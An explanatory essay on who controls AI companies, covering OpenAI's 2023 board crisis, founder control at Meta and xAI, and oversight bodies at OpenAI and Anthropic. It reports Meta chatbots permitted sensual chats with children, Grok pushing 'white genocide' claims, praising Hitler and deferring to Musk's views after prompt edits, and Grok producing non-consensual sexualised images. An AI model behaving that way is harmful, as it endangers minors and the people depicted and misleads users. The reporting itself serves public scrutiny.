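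OpenAI's lawyer then took Sutskever through the memo claim by claim. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of a previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who said she had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it. He had not talked to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he could not say whether they had done so. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". None of this shows that the accusations were false, and Murati later repeated several of them under oath. But in November 2023 the directors' case relied heavily on one executive, and they could not test it without alerting Altman.

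Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened because several directors left the board. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman objected to it. Sutskever talked to Altman about asking Toner to leave the board and at one point supported the idea. If she had left, OpenAI employees would have held three of the five remaining seats. A few weeks later Sutskever voted with Toner to dismiss Altman.

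### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. It informed Microsoft shortly afterwards but did not notify the other investors, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. OpenAI's managers found out from the public announcement, in which the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). They made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, along with three senior researchers.

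On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety and called it "a breakdown in communication". Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

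That weekend the board also talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but the directors refused to reinstate him. That night they replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

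On Monday, staff circulated a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press had obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever also signed. He had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal after colleagues pressed him over the weekend to change sides.

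The directors gave way late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to the company, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In return, the old board kept Altman and Brockman off the new board at first and obtained a promise of an independent review from the new directors. In his message to staff, published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that he and Brockman were partners in running the company and had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart".

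### Why the legal power failed

OpenAI's rules did not require the directors to back down. Four of them remained after Friday, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority, so they could have kept Shear and refused to resign. But they could not make anyone work for Shear, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its researchers.

In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the outside directors had let management act while keeping the right to intervene, and their first problem was that they knew too little when they did intervene. They were removed from the company's daily work, and Sutskever said he had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. The outside directors also misjudged how the staff would react, as did Sutskever, who saw his colleagues every day and expected them not to "feel strongly either way".

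The directors then refused to explain themselves. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear reasons from them and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification, though much of their evidence had come from her. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive despite her complaints, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors may have kept quiet on legal advice or to protect their sources, but employees had only one vague sentence about candour to explain why a popular chief executive had been fired. When Altman asked Murati that weekend how things were going, she texted back "Sam this is very bad", in a message later shown to jurors (Fortune, 2026).

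The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive was among the investors working to bring Altman back. Once he returned, the sale was on again, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it would total up to $1 billion or possibly more. A $1 billion sale would come to about $1.3 million per employee if employees were the only sellers and all sold equally, which they surely would not have. Employees had signed papers accepting that the mission might cost them their stake, but they had not promised to stay if it did.

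Employees with a mortgage or a visa would have taken a risk by threatening to resign with no other job available. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed much of that risk and, more importantly, let everyone leave together. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to some of its technology, so the team could plausibly have continued its work there. Nadella told the court that he was worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. The offer would have benefited Microsoft whether or not the board gave in.

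### The WilmerHale review and the trial

A committee of two members of the new board, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the promised review and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale found that a loss of trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

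OpenAI did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. WilmerHale's client was a committee of the new board, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. The finding on safety can be reconciled with Toner's and McCauley's testimony if the directors treated the Deployment Safety Board episode as evidence about Altman's honesty and did not think GPT-4 Turbo itself was dangerous. The finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal is narrow, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it is not forced to.

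At the trial, Musk's lawyer opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, and he acknowledged having heard people call him a liar (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). In their main defence, which did not depend on Altman's character, OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, that he had attached no conditions to his donations, and that he was suing to damage a competitor.

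On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or enriched themselves unjustly. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

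None of the claims concerned whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Testimony about the dismissal was heard mainly because Musk's side wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and the verdict neither confirms nor refutes it, so readers have to judge the witnesses' credibility themselves. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, but Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified against its chief executive, which makes his testimony about Altman more credible.

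### An inner circle or the whole staff?

The five days can be seen as the victory of an inner circle over lawful oversight. Before the dismissal, executives had not given the board enough information. Afterwards, Altman, Brockman, Nadella and the investors behind Thrive worked to reverse the board's decision, though none of them had any right to choose OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's executives urged the directors to resign, according to the staff letter quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The jury saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed who should join the new board.

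But this circle was divided, since Murati and Sutskever had supplied the case against Altman. It also failed when it acted alone. The directors held out against Altman, the executives and the investors all weekend, and on Sunday night they hired Shear. They gave in only after 747 employees, nearly the entire staff, had threatened to leave. A small group could have organised that campaign, but it needed the support of most of the staff to succeed.

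The number of signatures doesn't measure the signatories' support for Altman. In the letter they mostly attacked the way the directors had handled the dismissal. They had not seen Sutskever's memo, so they could judge the board's conduct much better than Altman's. Some probably signed out of loyalty and others to save their shares or their jobs, and because almost everyone signed, a refusal would have been conspicuous. The signatories also wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and Altman returned before it became clear how many would.

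The directors had themselves behaved rather like an informal insider group. They had formal authority, but they prepared the decision in private talks with two executives, used a disappearing email, and warned almost nobody. Sutskever thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and he may have been right. But because of the secrecy, no one outside the group could vouch for the decision when the staff asked for reasons.

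On balance, the staff's rejection of a badly handled decision explains the reversal better than the influence of an inner circle does. The inner circle mattered more before and after the reversal, because executives controlled what the board knew, and Altman and his allies had a say in who replaced it. Both explanations apply to Microsoft's offer to hire the staff, which a few people at the top of that company put together over a weekend. The offer also accounts for much of the difference from Google, where the engineers who protested over Maven had no major investor offering to hire them all and no support from their own executives.

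## Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI both hold dual-class shares, which give them a majority of the votes although they own a much smaller share of the company. If either man fell out with his board, he could probably replace the directors before they removed him. At OpenAI, Sam Altman could not vote out the directors who dismissed him, so he needed the support of Microsoft and nearly all the staff to get his job back.

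### Votes and shares at Meta

Members of the public who invest in Meta buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg holds almost all of them. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting in May, lists the holdings on 1 April 2026. They work out as follows, in millions:

| | Class A | Class B | All shares | Votes |
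|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 0.6 | 341.8 | 342.5 (13.5%) | 3,418.9 (60.8%) |
| Everyone else | 2,195.4 | 0.6 | 2,196.0 (86.5%) | 2,200.9 (39.2%) |

Zuckerberg would win a vote by about 61% to 39% even if every other shareholder opposed him. He could also sell nearly a third of his stake and keep control, assuming that any Class B share he sells becomes a Class A share, as is usual. If he kept a fraction s of all shares, he would have 10s votes out of a total of 1 + 9s, which is a majority as long as s is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

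Meta's shareholders elect every director each year, so Zuckerberg can replace the whole board within twelve months. Stock exchange rules exempt a company with a controlling shareholder from having a majority of independent directors. Meta has one anyway. The board classed 11 of its 12 nominees in 2026 as independent, meaning it saw no business or personal tie likely to interfere with their judgment, but they still owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. The board argues in the proxy statement that the share structure lets management focus on the long term, and that the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, is a counterbalance to Zuckerberg. Kimmitt and his colleagues can question Zuckerberg and may well persuade him, but they have little chance of overruling him. Meta's annual report, quoted in a shareholder filing published by ICCR (2026), lists Zuckerberg's control among the risks of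 owning Class A shares.

At the May meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote won 26.5% of the vote. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov calculates that it would have won 85.2% without Zuckerberg's shares. The director John Elkann kept his seat although he won only 44.6% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. But the other shareholders gave little support to proposals to restrain Meta's AI. Without Zuckerberg's shares, one on data protection and chatbots would have won only 21.3%, and one on child safety and executive pay 11.1%. Equal voting would let shareholders dismiss Zuckerberg, but these results suggest they would not have used it to change the chatbots.

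Shareholders who are outvoted can still sue. In November 2025, a suit accusing Meta's directors of failing to oversee Zuckerberg on privacy was settled for $190 million, according to the sponsors of the one-vote proposal. But this option is becoming more limited. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, describes how Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, changed its company law after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies to other states. The new law makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over deals in which they have a conflict of interest.

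### Musk's control of xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and whoever controls his rocket company, SpaceX, now controls xAI. xAI bought his social network, X, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*.

On 20 May 2026 SpaceX filed to list its shares on Nasdaq, with trading expected from late June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It too has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Before the offering Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, as investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports.

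Musk's position is even stronger than Zuckerberg's. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, gives Class B holders alone the right to choose a majority of the board. New investors buy Class A shares, so they cannot outvote Musk on those seats however many they buy. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension funds that objected to the plan pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his job. The funds put his share of the equity at 42% and his share of the votes at 79%, which is lower than the figure in the filing.

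A listed company has to publish far more about its finances and risks than xAI did as a private one, so the listing lets outsiders learn more about xAI, but it doesn't give them much power over it. They may also find it hard to sue, because SpaceX is based in Texas. Renta writes that a company there can now bar suits against insiders by anyone without a very large shareholding.

Zuckerberg and Musk hold power under written rules, whereas no rule defines who belongs to an informal insider group or what powers it has. But neither founder can attend to every product himself, so informal power in their companies belongs to the people who choose what to bring to the founder and who tell everyone else what he wants.

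### Meta's chatbot rulebook

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide how the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp should behave. Global News ran the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. One of the acceptable examples was a reply admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also noted that the examples, which recorded what Meta would tolerate, were not necessarily ideal or even preferable behaviour.

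According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. This looks like the kind of formal review a reformer might recommend. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He didn't explain how they had passed the review. The reviewers may have skimmed a very long document, or they may have read the passages and thought them acceptable because management wanted less restrictive chatbots.

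Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them but before the story came out. It left other passages that Reuters had questioned, including one that allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It declined to release the revised version. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the passages on children "inexplicable" and urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether (Markey). Meta did not go that far at first, but it soon changed the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and conversations about self-harm (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025).

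### Zuckerberg's part in the decisions

The evidence of what Zuckerberg knew or wanted comes from a lawsuit rather than the rulebook. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The original complaint did not cover chatbots. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, asked for Meta's chatbot records late in the case, and Meta objected that producing them in the time left was "entirely infeasible". Torrez won the argument at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

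Some of those records became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages from early 2024, when Meta was releasing companion chatbots. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic companions portrayed as minors was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation, and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

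In a February message, an employee reported Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic ones with underage characters. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its policy in terms of choice and non-censorship, and to allow adults racier conversations about sex. In March, one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

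Torrez argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's advice. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even those showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users and that adults be prevented from creating underage romantic partners.

Stone has a point about the underage characters, since Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on that issue. But his reported instruction did not rule out explicit conversations with older teenagers or romance, short of explicit sex, with younger ones. The evidence that he refused parental controls is plain but second-hand. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited. The March message is one employee's account of what managers said he had decided, and the managers may have been repeating a clear instruction or exaggerating a casual remark.

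Either way, the words "Mark decision" ended the discussion. The safety staff could not successfully appeal to the board, and they may have had no way to check what Zuckerberg had actually said. In a company controlled by its founder, a manager who can credibly report the founder's wishes has a good deal of authority, whatever their title.

### The New Mexico judgment

Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version. The trial began on 2 February. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, one of the state's expert witnesses, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time.

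On 24 March the jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards treatment and prevention. Most of the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) is about social media, but one short section deals with chatbots. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safeguards, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as instructed. He ordered the company to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop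 adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

These orders are firmer than the ones on social media feeds. Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because federal law protects platforms that display other people's posts and the First Amendment protects speech. Chatbots, by contrast, write their own replies, as the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek pointed out to Reuters when the rulebook came out.

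Enforcement may be harder, because Meta has to know which users are under 18, and the judge himself called the age checks he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient". He also refused to appoint an independent monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta will appeal and has no deadline for introducing the measures. The company said it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online". Meta was the only defendant, and the chatbot orders do not change who decides such questions inside the company.

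In October 2026, in a separate case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a much larger sum, $25 billion (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own app and also answers questions in public on X. Like other chatbots it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary English that the company's software places in front of every conversation. Training a model takes months and many people. Anyone with access to the system prompt can change it in a minute by typing a sentence, and the new instruction applies to every user at once. An employee who would need a large team's help to retrain Grok can therefore change what it tells millions of people alone.

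In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3 as a "maximally truth-seeking" model, users got it to reveal its prompt. They found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

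The second change was more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including some about baseball. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims. The replies stopped within hours. The next day xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had bypassed the usual code review and made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person or announce any penalty.

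The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Both explanations come from xAI, and nobody outside the company has been able to check them. Musk's public statements made people suspect him in May, but no evidence has emerged that he ordered the change. "Unauthorized" means only that the person lacked permission, and Musk could have given permission for the same sentence. xAI's new checks restrain employees, but they may not restrain Musk, because he employs the reviewers.

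On 6 July that year, xAI added a line to Grok's prompts telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Because the prompts were now public, outsiders could see the addition and watch xAI delete it. xAI later blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions and had been active for 16 hours. Publishing the prompts had made the cause easier to investigate, but xAI's other remedies, the review and the monitoring team, had not prevented the posts.

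Musk was meanwhile correcting Grok publicly. When Grok told a user that month that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fed by misinformation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times found that the next version gave the biggest threat as low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. Users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and was searching for its maker's views, and changed the prompt to stop this.

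### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, X gave its users a simple way to have Grok edit any picture posted on the site. Many used it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, by replying to a picture and asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or something more revealing. Grok posted the results under the original picture, where the person and people they knew could see them.

Because the images were posted publicly, outsiders could also estimate the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December. Using AI to help sort them, it estimated that Grok had made around 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represents 230 in the total, so the estimate for children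 must rest on about 100 pictures, and chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The group did not examine users' requests, so its figures also include invented people and pictures already sexualised before Grok edited them.

The New York Times, counting more narrowly, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with roughly 200,000 for the Times and 270,000 for the campaign group. The three counted different things over different periods, but all three daily figures are in or near the hundreds of thousands.

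Press reports based on unnamed sources suggest that Musk had wanted looser limits. CNN reported in January that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained at a recent meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three xAI safety staff, including the head of product safety, Vincent Stark, announced their departures around then, though none gave the images as a reason. In February The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned that the tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities. It also reported that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If this is accurate, the people who objected were too few and had too little authority to stop the release.

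Musk at first treated the matter as the users' responsibility, and wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Governments thought that X and xAI were responsible too. These were the main official actions in early 2026:

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report on removing unlawful images |
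| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
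| 26 January | European Commission | Opened proceedings under its law on online platforms |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an inquiry into X |

On 9 January X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but did not stop them, and people could still use the separate Grok app for free. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on Grok later that month and Indonesia did so at the start of February, after the company gave assurances.

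The restrictions only partly worked. Reuters journalists later gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The January cases relied on existing laws about online platforms, privacy and illegal images, none of which was written for a company whose own model makes the picture. Members of the European Parliament who were then negotiating changes to the EU's AI Act pressed for an explicit ban. It became part of the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

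The ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps built for the purpose and to systems put on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use. The safeguards requirement matters most for xAI, which could otherwise reply that Grok is a general tool that some people misuse. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's outright bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because SpaceX is xAI's parent, the fine could be much larger than one based on xAI's turnover alone.

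### How long each change took

The companies' own changes came at very different speeds, and so did the legal ones.

| Product | Public disclosure | Company's main change | Binding rule on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Users found the line | Same day | None |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Users saw the replies | Within hours; new checks announced the next day | None |
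| Grok's image tool | Late December 2025 | About two weeks | EU ban, after 11 months |
| Meta's companions for teenagers | Reuters report, August 2025 | Five months to remove access | New Mexico order, after 12 months, under appeal |

The table makes Meta look better than it should, because its staff had objected in January 2024, two years before the company removed teenagers' access to its AI companions. Grok's errors were public immediately, but conversations with Meta's companions were private, so outsiders had to wait for journalists' tests, a leaked rulebook and a court order for documents.

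What the company stood to lose also mattered. xAI lost nothing by deleting a sentence from a prompt, but image editing and companion chatbots attracted users, and X and Meta each tried a partial measure before a stricter one. The effects of regulators and public anger are hard to separate. X first limited Grok's images before any country had blocked the chatbot, but it imposed the stricter limit within four days of the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Meta withdrew its companions from teenagers less than two weeks before the New Mexico trial, which may have influenced the decision.

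Founder control probably made some of these reversals faster. Musk could restrict the image tool and Zuckerberg could withdraw the companions without a committee's agreement. For the same reason, either could relax the limits again as soon as attention moved elsewhere. The New Mexico order and the EU ban limit some of that freedom, though the order covers one state with about two million people and the ban is only days old.

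## Safety committees and trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic

Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who oppose them, but the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic give people outside management some power over the executives. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and a group of trustees chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Critics object that such overseers depend on the executives for information and, to some extent, for their positions, so their authority may be only formal.

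### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit with little say over the business. The capped-profit company was to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and focused on charitable work.

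OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so they could have fought the plan in court. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

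The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the first plan. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

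The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, not its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors as long as the foundation keeps that stock. The foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can do so too by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

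Removing directors against the foundation's wishes would be hard. If votes follow the stakes of October 2025, its opponents would need about 90% of the shares it doesn't own, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the foundation would appoint the replacements. The bigger risk is probably that the foundation's board will one day agree to give up its special stock or weaken the rights attached to it. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The office could use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

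### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board, not the company's, can intervene.

OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, and Altman left it. The committee then had four members. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat after the upheaval of 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

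OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General lets the committee require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI had described this power more modestly, as authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The agreement sets no time limit on a halt and gives executives no right of appeal, so on paper the committee can stop a release outright. Most halts would presumably still be delays, since the company could add safeguards and try again.

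The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The scope of this right depends on the committee's practice before the restructuring and on a board resolution of 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain notes that the resolution is apparently not public, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval.

As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security. The foundation can also ask for access to the company's research, models and employees, free of charge. If the company disputes what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

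The committee answers to the foundation's board, which could presumably narrow the committee's powers, though the foundation must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change. On safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. According to the interpretation in Not For Private Gain, this rule lets the attorneys general intervene if the committee approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

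Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter told an interviewer that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but the memorandum doesn't require it to disclose the committee's interventions. The committee could therefore block a model, or approve every model it reviews, without the public finding out.

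### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has always been a public benefit corporation and has no nonprofit above it. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees' power comes from special Class T shares, which let them elect a growing number of directors. By 2026 the number had reached four out of seven.

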